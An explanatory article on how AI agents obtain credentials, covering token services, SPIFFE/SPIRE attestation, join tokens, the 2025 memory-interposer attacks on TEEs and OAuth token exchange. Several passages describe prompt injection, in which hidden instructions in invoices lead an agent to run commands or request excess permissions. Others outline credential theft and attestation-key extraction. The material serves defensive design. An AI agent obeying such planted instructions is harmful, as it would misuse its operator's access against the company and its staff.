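# Security token services for AI agents when workload attestation is unavailable

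## How AI agents get credentials, and when attestation is unavailable

A security token service (STS) checks a request and issues a temporary credential. The requesting program uses the credential to access another service and requests a new one when it expires. Cloud providers have long offered these services to ordinary software. AI agents are a new use for these services, because a single agent may need access to a mailbox, a database and a code repository for one task, and many agents still get that access from keys that never expire.

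An agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services to carry out a task. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. In the loop it describes, the agent sends the model the context it has, calls the tool selected by the model's output, and returns the result to the model, repeating until a stopping condition holds. The draft treats an agent as one kind of workload, a running piece of software that needs to identify itself to other software. The program needs credentials because it, rather than the language model, contacts services such as a mailbox or database.

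Suppose a company's accounts department runs an invoice agent. It reads invoices from one folder in the company's cloud storage, works out what the company owes to whom, and enters proposed payments in the payment system, where a clerk approves or rejects them. The agent needs permission only to read that folder and create proposals, not to read other folders or approve payments. The invoices come from outside, so anyone who can send the company a bill can give the agent text to read.

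The storage service and the payment system are relying services. Each receives a credential and decides whether to allow the request by checking authentication (who or what is calling) and authorization (whether that caller may make this request). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the two checks because they fail in different ways, and an agent with a valid token may still lack the authority for a given request. For example, the storage service can correctly identify the invoice agent and should still refuse it access to the personnel folder. Agents also often act for a user. In that case, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, the system also has to authenticate the user and record what the user delegated.

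### What a lasting key gives a thief

The quickest way to get the invoice agent running is to generate an API key for each of the two systems and paste both into a configuration file. An API key works as a bearer token, a string of characters that a service accepts from anyone who holds it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes coding agents that inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as a GitHub access token or a cloud login profile. Anyone who copies one of these credentials can use it from any machine, for everything it permits.

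A stranger in another country could then read every folder the accounts department's key opens until someone notices and cancels it. That may take a while, because the requests use the company's own key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo published by NIST, the US standards institute, describes API keys as giving broad access with no finer limits. That is slightly overstated, because some providers let customers restrict a key, though customers have to set those restrictions. The post also criticizes the practice of leaving keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

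Users sometimes have to give agents long-term keys, so carelessness is only part of the explanation. Much agent software connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools, often need their own key for the service behind them. The safer alternative is usually OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it a password. But the security firm Trail of Bits noted in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that many services do not support OAuth, so the user has to supply a long-term key. The firm found that the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which often come from a configuration file.

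A long-lived key is also more dangerous in an agent than in a conventional program. Agents read untrusted material, which can contain a prompt injection (text planted to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions). They start other programs, which their own safeguards do not monitor. Ganesan adds that no human checks each step.

Estimates of how many agents still use static keys depend heavily on what researchers count. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) provides the best measurement. The researchers sent the protocol's opening handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Of these, 29% relied on a static token or API key, 30% used OAuth, and 41% required no authentication. Excluding the open servers,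 many of which are probably tests and demonstrations, just under half used static keys. However, the study counted servers, and one server may have a single user or thousands. The percentages also cover only how callers log in to the server, not how the server authenticates to the systems behind it.

Surveys of organisations suggest the same thing, though less precisely. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Forty-four percent said they used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% said they used or planned to use usernames and passwords. These figures don't separate current from planned use, and the identity-software company Strata Identity paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*,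 reports on a newer survey that asked a slightly different question. The software company Postman surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, and three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program. The share was 43% among companies that call themselves "API-first", which are better organised on most other measures and run more agents.

### What a token service changes

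With an STS in place, the invoice agent no longer stores a key to the folder. It authenticates to the STS, which looks up what the agent is allowed to access and issues a token that permits only reading the invoice folder. The token has a lifetime (the time from issue to expiry) of perhaps fifteen minutes. The agent presents the token to the storage service, which checks that it is genuine, has not expired and permits the request. When the token expires, the agent requests another.

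Downscoping means issuing a credential with fewer permissions than the authority it derives from. The permissions can be very narrow. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do to cloud systems, gives the example of an agent that has to change a firewall and receives a temporary credential permitting one type of change to one named set of firewall rules. The design uses short lifetimes of 60 seconds for tokens from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 15 minutes for credentials on Amazon's cloud, where that is the minimum.

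Someone who steals the invoice agent's token can access only one folder, and only until the token's fifteen minutes run out. The narrow permission probably protects the accounts department more than the short lifetime does, because a script can copy a folder of invoices in well under fifteen minutes. The short lifetime matters more against a thief who wants repeated access. Kasselman and colleagues note that short-lived credentials can also replace an explicit revocation procedure, which saves the operator some work. The token from the STS may still be a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use until it expires. The remedy is a sender-constrained token, which works only with proof that the caller holds a particular private key.

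An STS often sits inside or behind a credential broker, a component that holds or can obtain access to services and gives agents a limited form of that access. Such designs are meant to prevent one agent from collecting keys to a dozen services and becoming an attractive target. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), another draft for the IETF, keeps long-lived credentials in the broker and away from agents altogether, so the broker needs very good protection.

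### The initial credential problem

The STS must authenticate an agent before issuing it a token. Even fifteen-minute tokens would protect nothing if the STS issued them to every caller. The agent therefore needs an initial credential, often called "secret zero", to authenticate to the STS.

Suppose the invoice agent's initial credential is a password in a configuration file. A thief who copies the password can request a token from the STS, then request another when it expires after fifteen minutes. The thief's access lasts as long as the password does, so the tokens' short lifetime does little to limit the theft. The company is still better off than when the agent used an API key, because the STS issues only the tokens the invoice agent is allowed to have, can log every request, and lets the operator revoke the password in one place. Putting the password in a secure vault leaves a similar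 problem, since the agent must then authenticate to the vault.

This difficulty is acute for software that runs on other people's machines. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 OAuth-enabled MCP servers in detail and found that all of them dealt with client programs running in environments that end users or other outsiders control, where a program cannot reliably keep a secret. One response is dynamic client registration, an OAuth feature adopted by MCP that lets any program register itself and receive credentials on the spot, without needing a secret in advance. South calls this a critical flaw because an open registration point creates large numbers of anonymous clients. Their credentials are valid, but the issuer does not know who they belong to.

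Workload attestation can end the regress. Before granting a credential, the issuer checks evidence about a running workload and its environment, such as which program it is or which machine it runs on. A workload that passes the check receives a credential called an attested workload identity. In the best case the agent needs no stored secret, so a thief who copies its files to another computer and tries to use them there fails the check. Kasselman and colleagues compare attestation to the proof of identity that a person gives when opening an account. In their model, the evidence determines whether the agent gets a credential, of what type, and with what contents. Their definition of attestation also includes an operator's own assertion about the agent, which stretches the term, since an operator can assert things that nobody has checked.

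Successful attestation shows that a trusted process is calling but does not guarantee what that process will do next, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity*. If an agent follows instructions that a supplier hid in an invoice, it will still pass attestation because it is still the right program on the right machine. An operator who has to do without attestation therefore loses a defence against impostors, but would have needed a separate defence against hijacked agents anyway.

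### Why attestation may be unavailable

The agent often runs on a machine that the STS operator does not control. For example, a retailer cannot install attestation software on the computers of customers who send shopping assistants to its website, and it has little reason to trust what an unknown computer reports about itself. NIST acknowledges in its post that enterprises have little or no control over agent identity in consumer settings. Enterprises may even struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially if the customer has given the agent a password.

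Attesting agents on laptops is difficult even when the company owns the laptops. The same post describes the common practice of running an agent under the user's own account, which lets the agent impersonate the user and makes it hard to keep a central register of agents. Ganesan judges that workload identity systems "fit developer laptops poorly". Part of the reason is surely that in a data centre a central system starts each program from a known copy, which the checker can use for comparison, while people on laptops start whatever programs they like. Malicious code that arrives in a software package can run with the same privileges as the agent, and the two may be hard to tell apart. Many laptops contain a chip that stops anyone from copying a private key, but the chip does not isolate the software that uses the key.

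The invoice agent might instead run on another company's platform, as part of a hosted product. The accounts department only rents this system, so it cannot install its own checks underneath it. The platform may supply a platform assertion, a signed statement identifying the workload that is calling. This can be good evidence if the accounts department trusts the company that signs it.

Many organisations have never set up attestation. It requires someone to record which workloads to expect and how to recognise them, and in the Postman survey fewer than a quarter of companies kept a list of the agents they run. There is also no settled advice. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed as open questions what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

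Finally, attestation infrastructure can break. The model of Kasselman and colleagues uses attestation for every renewal as well as the first issue. If credentials last an hour, an outage of the attestation service leaves every agent without a valid credential within the hour. The operator can let the work stop or issue credentials on weaker evidence until the service recovers. The second option lets an attacker who can cause an outage decide when the weaker rules apply.

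### Two uses of a token service

People who say a token service helps "where attestation isn't supported" may mean either of two situations, and the resulting security differs greatly between them.

In one case, the agent has passed attestation but the relying service cannot use the result. For example, the invoice agent may hold an attested workload identity, while the payment system dates from 2009 and accepts only its own tokens. The STS can then give the agent a credential that the payment system accepts. Kasselman and colleagues provide for this case by having the agent trade its primary credential for a secondary one that a proprietary or legacy system accepts, for example through OAuth token exchange, a standard protocol for swapping one token for another. An IETF draft on trustworthy credentials assigns the job to a credential broker, which takes attestation results and issues the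 ordinary keys, tokens or certificates that older services already support.

Red Hat's *The last mile* describes a working pattern in which a gateway checks the agent's identity against policy, then obtains a short-lived, narrowly scoped credential for Amazon's cloud, GitHub or a database. Only the gateway holds the master credentials. If the agent passed attestation at the start, the final token depends on that check, even though the payment system never receives the attestation evidence.

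In the other situation, nobody has attested the caller. The STS cannot get strong evidence, so it uses fallback issuance, which means issuing a temporary credential on weaker evidence such as a stored secret, a platform assertion or a user's login. Ganesan discusses a scheme based on a user's login, in which a company's login system decides which applications an agent may reach. Nothing in the scheme shows what key the agent holds or where it is running. If a clerk in accounts logs in and the invoice agent requests a token based on that login, the STS can verify that the clerk logged in, but not whether the request comes from the invoice agent or another program on the clerk's laptop.

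A token issued on the strength of a copied password can be identical to one issued to a verified machine, with the same fifteen-minute lifetime and read-only access to one folder. A vendor who promises "short-lived, scoped credentials" may be offering either. Kasselman and colleagues allow a credential to carry attestation evidence as an extra attribute, but don't require it. If the issuer omits it and the storage service has no other source of the information, the service will treat both tokens the same way.

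## SPIRE: identity issued after checking the workload

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for giving a workload an identity that other software can verify. SPIRE, the SPIFFE Runtime Environment, is its reference implementation. Both are projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software for data centres. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production.

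CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes two checks, one on the infrastructure under a workload and one on how the workload came to be running there. A workload that passes both receives an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), SPIFFE's form of attested workload identity. The SVID contains a name such as `spiffe://example.org/invoice-agent`. Here `example.org` identifies the trust domain, which is all the workloads whose identities come from one signing authority.

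An SVID can be an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of signed text. The certificate works only with its private key, while the JWT is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a certificate and five minutes for a JWT, probably because of this difference. A thief who copies both the certificate and its private key from the invoice agent's memory can still use them on another machine until the certificate expires.

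### From the machine check to the SVID

A SPIRE server keeps the list of expected workloads and signs their SVIDs. The operator also installs a small program called the SPIRE agent on every machine that runs those workloads. This program, which is not an AI agent, inspects processes and hands out SVIDs.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows one request on Amazon's cloud, beginning with node attestation, the step that verifies the machine. When the SPIRE agent starts, it gets an identity document from Amazon, a platform assertion that names the virtual machine, and sends it to the server. The server confirms with Amazon that the document is valid and may look up more about the machine, such as the tags its owner has attached. The server then issues the SPIRE agent an SVID of its own.

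The SPIRE agent uses its SVID to fetch the registration entries for its machine, which the operator wrote in advance. Each entry contains the SPIFFE ID to issue, the machine or group of machines where the workload may run, and the selectors, which are facts used to recognise the workload. The SPIRE server sends a machine only the entries that apply to it, so an attacker who takes over the company's web server cannot obtain the invoice agent's identity from there. The SPIRE agent then requests and stores an SVID for every entry it has received, so it holds one for the invoice agent before the invoice agent starts.

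When the invoice agent starts, it connects to a local socket (a channel open only to programs on the same machine) and requests its SVID without presenting a password or key. Segat (2026) notes in *Federating Trust Perimeters* that this interface is unauthenticated by design, which is why the SPIRE agent and the workload have to share a machine. The SPIRE agent identifies the calling process through the operating system's kernel. It then looks up facts about that process, such as its user account or, on Kubernetes, its service account, and compares them with the selectors. If all the selectors in an entry match, the SPIRE agent gives the invoice agent its SVID.

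The SPIRE agent also replaces certificates automatically as they near expiry. The invoice agent never needs a stored secret, which solves the initial credential problem for the workload. The machine still has to prove its own identity, and it does so with Amazon's signature.

Prakash objects that SPIRE needs dedicated servers and a certificate authority, and that certificates take too long to issue for short-lived agents. The first objection is fair. The second is only partly right, since the SPIRE agent has usually obtained the certificate in advance. A delay does arise if every short-lived agent needs its own name, because someone must then register each one, and by default the server reloads its list of entries every five seconds. An agent that runs for three seconds could finish before its registration took effect. A hundred identical invoice agents can avoid this delay by sharing one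 entry, but the payment system then can't tell them apart.

### Two registrations for the invoice agent

How much an SVID proves depends on the selectors that the operator chose. Suppose the invoice agent runs under user account 1200 on the company's finance servers. Following the format in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, the quickest registration uses the account alone:

```
spire-server entry create \
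    -parentID spiffe://example.org/finance-servers \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/invoice-agent \
    -selector unix:uid:1200
```

This admits any process that runs under account 1200 on a finance server. If a malicious software package is installed under that account, its code can connect to the socket and collect the invoice agent's SVID. Any shell command that the invoice agent starts can do the same. Ordinary server software seldom runs commands from strangers, but an AI agent with a command-line tool may run one it reads in an invoice.

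A stronger registration adds the location of the program file and its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file:

```
spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/finance-servers \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/invoice-agent \
    -selector unix:uid:1200 \
    -selector unix:path:/opt/invoice-agent/bin/invoice-agent \
    -selector unix:sha256:<hash of the program file>
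```

SPIRE now refuses the malicious package and the shell command, because each runs from a different file. It also refuses a tampered copy of the invoice agent. It still issues an identity if somebody logs in to account 1200 and starts the genuine program with a different configuration file, such as one with new instructions for the language model.

Many agents are written in Python. The program file of a running Python script is the Python interpreter, so the path and hash identify the interpreter rather than the script, and every Python script under account 1200 would pass the check. The operator can avoid this by compiling the agent into a single file, or by running it in a container (a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs) and registering the container image's hash, which Otsuka and colleagues include among the properties that SPIRE can check.

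The stronger selectors also take more work. CNCFStack's *Agent plugin*, a copy of SPIRE's documentation for Unix systems, shows that path and hash checks are off by default. To use them on Linux, the SPIRE agent will probably have to run as root, the administrator account, or under the same account as the workload. Hashing very large files can use up the machine's resources, which an attacker can exploit. The operator must also register the new hash of each invoice agent release before that release can get an identity.

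Some SPIRE registrations check less about a workload than others. A Microsoft runbook registers an agent's identity with the single selector `unix:uid:0`, which matches every process running as root on that machine. An example in HPE's support page *Enable Spire XName Validation Error* also requires root, but adds the group and the program's exact path. Both registrations are legitimate and lead to properly signed SVIDs, so a relying service that sees only the SVID cannot tell which kind of registration produced it.

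### Join tokens

Node attestation needs proof of which machine is calling. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each supply this proof for virtual machines in their clouds, and Kubernetes does the same for machines in a cluster. Elsewhere, SPIRE can use a key held in a security chip or a certificate that the machine already has. For a machine with none of these, such as an old server in the accounts department's own building, SPIRE offers the join token.

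A join token is a secret that the server generates and an administrator copies to the new machine. The SPIRE agent presents it when it first connects. The token works only once and expires after ten minutes by default. Microsoft's runbook extends the limit to an hour, presumably to give the administrator time to finish the installation.

This is fallback issuance inside an attestation system. The SPIRE server verifies only that the caller has the token. If a thief reads the token from an installation script and uses it first, the SPIRE server gives the thief's computer the identity meant for the accounts department's server. The thief doesn't need a copy of the invoice agent, because only the SPIRE agent inspects processes, and the SPIRE server signs SVIDs for a machine's registered workloads before any of them requests one. A fake SPIRE agent can therefore request the invoice agent's SVID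 and skip the inspection.

The one-time rule helps the defender. If a thief uses the token first, the real server will fail to join, and an alert administrator will investigate. The thief also has to act within minutes, whereas a stolen API key might work for years. But after joining, the thief's machine can keep renewing its SVIDs until somebody removes it. The SVIDs of workloads on that machine may not show that a join token was the only evidence of the machine's identity, unless the operator includes this in their names.

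Teleport, whose access-control software admits machines in a similar way, warns that joining with a secret is "inherently prone to secret exfiltration" and advises customers to use a platform's proof where one exists. That advice also makes sense for SPIRE users. If they have to use join tokens for some machines, they can register their most sensitive workloads only on machines that joined by a stronger method.

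### Hardware attestation

SPIRE's inspection relies on accurate information from the operating system. Anyone who controls the kernel can make one process look like another and can read the SVIDs that the SPIRE agent has stored. This includes the machine's administrator and may include the cloud provider that rents out the machine. Hardware attestation is meant to give a correct result even if the administrator or provider is hostile.

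It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area in which the processor encrypts memory and keeps the operating system out. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

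Suppose a key service should release the invoice agent's payment key only to a genuine copy of the agent inside a TEE. As the TEE starts, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the code loaded into it. The agent creates a new key pair inside the TEE and requests a quote, which is a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the new public key, signed with an attestation key that traces back to the chipmaker. A verifier checks the signature, confirms that the chipmaker still regards the machine as up to date, and compares the measurement with the expected one. If all three checks pass, the key service encrypts the payment key so that it can be read only with the new private key, which has never left the TEE.

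SPIRE inspects workloads locally, whereas the verifier can be on another continent. Segat describes several attempts to combine local inspection with remote verification. One experimental plug-in lets SPIRE issue identities on a machine only while the machine passes checks by Keylime, a separate program that uses a security chip to check the machine's software. Two draft standards would connect hardware evidence to the workload's identity credential, but no working group has adopted either.

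*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) goes further and ties the token for each class of action to the measurement of the trusted execution environment, so that other software on the same machine cannot reuse it. Sharma puts a remote attestation check at 200 milliseconds or more, which is too slow to repeat for every action, and proposes letting each check remain valid for 60 seconds in a hospital setting. Sharma has not yet tested the design on production hardware.

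### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three ways to defeat TEEs on servers. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between the processor and a memory module.

KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the cheapest interposer, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. The researchers say it can later be switched "with just a flip of a switch" to redirect protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The attack affects servers with older DDR4 memory, needs limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. KU Leuven suggests that data-centre maintenance staff or a government agency could get that access.

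WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targets DDR4 but only observes memory traffic, without altering it. The second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

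The third attack works on current servers with DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) again spent under $1,000, on the kind of equipment that earlier work had priced at about $170,000. They assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to modify the machine's kernel, partly to steer the target data onto the one memory channel the equipment can observe.

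The attack exploits a shortcut in the encryption. To protect up to a terabyte of memory where earlier chips had managed 512 megabytes, Intel chose a method under which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An eavesdropper can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values. That is enough to break a digital signature. Intel's attestation keys use ECDSA, a standard scheme that requires a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. The signing code processes *k* in short chunks and looks up each chunk in a table. By recognising which encrypted table entry the code reads, the attackers learn *k* piece by piece. The private key *d* then follows from

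*d* = (*s* · *k* − *z*) / *r* (mod *n*)

where *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *z* is the hash of the signed message and *n* is a published constant. Only *k* was secret, so a single observed signature gives away the key.

Chuang and colleagues took such a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it they could sign a quote for any code on any computer, without a TEE. They also presented Nvidia's attestation from a different machine as their own, and ran AI workloads that appeared protected but were not. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

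The chipmakers have not disputed the findings. They argue that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks, a point Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) also makes. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, but noted that an optional integrity mode on its newer server processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Nvidia learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

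The vendors' answer is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. A criminal on the internet who wants the invoice agent's credentials cannot get into Amazon's data centre to solder a circuit board into a server. But the company still has to trust the provider's staff more than the sales material for TEEs implied.

A valid quote is much weaker evidence when the computer belongs to a stranger. Chuang and colleagues found this weakness in several blockchain networks, which let any machine join from anywhere if it presented a valid quote. A retailer that accepted shopping agents on the same terms would have the same problem. An attacker could buy one server, extract its key at home and produce valid quotes for as many fake agents as they wanted.

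Some of those networks have started to check that a machine is in a known cloud, or to accept only listed processors. Intel similarly advises relying parties to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and says owners can show which platforms they control. This works, but the verifier then has to trust both the chip and whoever guards the building.

### What an attested identity proves

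Under the stronger registration above, the invoice agent's SVID is evidence that a process under account 1200, on a finance server, was running the registered program file when it called the SPIRE agent. This is much stronger evidence than a copied password, but it holds only if the kernel was not compromised and nobody stole the SVID afterwards.

SPIRE's check leaves out much of what determines an AI agent's behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues say that no current authentication method covers the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or the intent behind the next action. The invoice agent probably sends its text to a language model on another company's servers. That company can replace the model without changing anything on the finance server, and SPIRE will still issue the same SVID. An operator can include the system prompt in the check by building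 it into the program or container image, but no selector on the finance server can detect a change to a model hosted elsewhere.

The process can also be compromised after the check. Malicious code loaded into the running program does not change the file on disk or its hash. A prompt injection changes no code, so checking more often would not catch it. Experiments with hijacked agents support this, and the useful defences apply to the agents' permissions and actions.

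Moving the agent into a TEE has the same limit. Sharma's design restricts the model's output to permitted types of action, but Sharma concedes that a harmful action in the correct form will still go through and leave "a clean compliance record" in the log.

An SVID also does not grant permissions. Segat stresses that SPIFFE handles only authentication and leaves authorization to policy engines and separate credentials.

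## OAuth token exchange: trading one token for a narrower one

An SVID identifies the invoice agent but grants it no permissions, so the agent still needs a token that the storage service will accept. When the agent works for a clerk, the token should identify the clerk as well. OAuth token exchange is the general protocol for getting such a token from an STS. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program presents one or two tokens to an STS and receives a new one.

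### The request and the response

Suppose a clerk signs in to the accounts department's web page and asks the invoice agent to process the morning's bills. The page passes the clerk's access token to the agent. That token permits everything the clerk may do, so the agent shouldn't forward it to the storage service. Instead it sends the STS this request, shown here without the encoding that web forms require:

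```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: sts.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

audience=invoice-storage
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<the clerk's access token>
&actor_token=<the invoice agent's JWT-SVID>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&scope=invoices:read
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
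```

The subject token represents the person the agent is working for, and the actor token represents the program that will use the new token. Here the actor token is the invoice agent's JWT-SVID, which SPIRE issued after checking the process. `audience` is the name of the service that will receive the new token. A client that knows only the service's network address can send that in a `resource` parameter instead. `scope` lists the permissions the agent wants. Each relying service defines its own scope names, so `invoices:read` has no meaning outside this company.

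A single request can name several services and several scopes, but it then covers every scope at every service. If the invoice agent named both the storage service and the payment system in a request for `read` and `create`, it would also be asking for permission to create files in storage. The agent can avoid this by making a separate request for each service.

If the request passes the STS's checks, the response looks like this:

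```
{
  "access_token": "<the new token>",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 900,
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"
}
```

The new token goes in a field called `access_token` for historical reasons, even if it is some other kind of token. `Bearer` marks it as a bearer token, and `expires_in` gives its lifetime in seconds. The token itself is a JWT with these fields, which the standards call claims:

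```
{
  "iss": "sts.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk@example.com",
  "aud": "invoice-storage",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1796466600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.org/invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The storage service checks the STS's signature, confirms that the token names it as the audience (`aud`) and has not expired (`exp`, in seconds since 1970), and allows only the actions listed in `scope`. The payment system would reject the same token because `aud` names the storage service.

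The clerk's original token remains valid after the exchange, which creates no lasting link between it and the agent's token. If an administrator revokes the clerk's token at 10:05, the agent's token keeps working until it expires, unless the operator has built a way to pass revocations on. The STS can also return a refresh token, which lets the agent obtain further tokens after the clerk's own has expired. Jones and colleagues expect this to be unusual. A refresh token is tempting for an invoice agent that works overnight, but it gives thieves another long-lived credential to steal.

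### Delegation and impersonation

The `act` (actor) claim makes this token an example of delegation. The token's subject (`sub`) is the clerk, and `act` identifies the invoice agent as the party using the clerk's authority. If the STS leaves out `act`, the result is impersonation, and the storage service cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk within the token's limits. Its log would show the clerk opening 400 invoices at three in the morning. After a theft, an investigator would not know whether to start with the clerk's laptop or the agent's server.

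Sending an actor token does not guarantee delegation, because the STS's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. The policy also determines which agents may act for which users. A `may_act` claim in the clerk's token can record this permission by naming a party that may act for the clerk. The STS can then refuse an exchange if the actor token identifies anyone else.

An agent may also hand part of a task to another agent. If the invoice agent asks a supplier checker to compare bank details, the supplier checker can exchange the token it received for one of its own. The STS nests the earlier actor inside the new one:

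```
"sub": "clerk@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.org/supplier-checker",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.org/invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies an earlier actor. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (Jones et al.) forbids relying services from using earlier actors in access decisions. So if the invoice agent's limits should also apply to the supplier checker, the STS has to apply them when it issues the supplier checker's token.

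### Narrowing is a policy of the server

RFC 8693 does not require the STS to issue a narrower token. The only required parameters are the grant type, the subject token and its type, so a client can leave out both audience and scope. In one of the standard's examples, a client exchanges a token with the scopes `orders`, `profile` and `history` without requesting a particular scope. The new token has a different audience but keeps all three scopes, and it expires about 50 minutes later than the old one.

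RFC 8693 does not forbid an STS from issuing a token with more permissions than the original. Authlete, which sells OAuth software, says in its guide *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the specification "does not define details that are necessary for secure token exchange".

Even in a demonstration of good practice, a token exchange can change the audience without narrowing the scopes. In a post for the identity-software company Ping Identity, Carbone describes a customer-support chatbot for a fictional phone company. A web portal exchanges the customer's token for one addressed to the agent, and the agent exchanges that token for one addressed to an MCP server. The first exchange drops the permission to use the chat. The second changes the audience but keeps the agent's two permissions, which let it read the customer's profile and payments.

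A sensible policy is to issue only those permissions that the user has, the agent may use and the request asks for. In set notation, where ∩ means "what these have in common":

*P*(token) = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(request)

Suppose the operator also lets the invoice agent read archived invoices, because the company's auditors use it too. A supplier's hidden instructions then lead the agent to request far more than the clerk's task needs, at both services at once:

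| Permission | Clerk has it | Agent may use it | Agent requests it | In the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice folder | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read archived invoices | no | yes | yes | no |
| Approve payments | yes | no | yes | no |
| Propose payments | yes | yes | no | no |

The clerk cannot use the agent to reach the archive, nor can the agent approve payments through the clerk. The STS must list the granted scopes in its response when they differ from the requested ones, so the agent's software can check what it received. Of the three terms, the request gives the least protection here, because the hijacked agent chooses what to request. The request is more useful against token theft, because a stolen token gives the thief little access if the agent requests little at a time.

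The rule also works for chains of agents. If the STS treats the permissions in each incoming token as the user's permissions for the next exchange, the supplier checker can never receive more permissions than the invoice agent had. The relying service then does not need to consult the nested history.

### Red Hat's demonstration

Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) introduces a demonstration in which an agent acting for a user can open only the documents that both are allowed to read. The user Bob may read finance and admin documents, and the agent summarizer-tech may read finance and engineering documents. Bob can open three of the five sample documents himself but only two through the agent, one about finance and one that is public. Another user, Carol, has access only to HR documents. Red Hat explains that if Carol asks summarizer-tech for files in cloud storage, the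 system refuses before contacting Amazon's token service because she and the agent have no permissions in common.

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) follows one request through the system. Alice, who may read engineering and finance documents, logs in through Keycloak, open-source login software that also serves as the STS, and selects the agent summarizer-tech. A proxy called AuthBridge intercepts her request on its way to the agent gateway and exchanges her token at Keycloak for one that names both Alice and the agent. AuthBridge is part of Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents on Kubernetes. The gateway sends the new token to the document service, which verifies Keycloak's signature and checks with a policy engine whether both Alice and summarizer-tech may read the document. The services connect to each other over mutual TLS, with each side presenting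 an SVID as its certificate.

A newly deployed agent has no permissions until someone adds it to the policy. This is a good default because an operator who forgets this step gets an agent that can do too little.

SPIRE has attested only the gateway's process, which may be running or contacting any number of agents. The SVID on the connection to the document service belongs to the gateway, while "summarizer-tech" is only a name inside the token. Red Hat notes that Kagenti can give each agent its own SPIFFE identity where the deployment allows it, which would be much better evidence of which agent is making the request.

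Red Hat's token also reverses the order in RFC 8693, making the agent the subject and Alice the actor. The demonstration's policy engine accepts this order and checks everyone in the chain, but other software may not. If summarizer-tech passed the task to a second agent, Alice would become a prior actor, and a service that followed the standard would have to ignore her permissions. Red Hat's earlier post, *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), puts the user and the agent in the standard positions.

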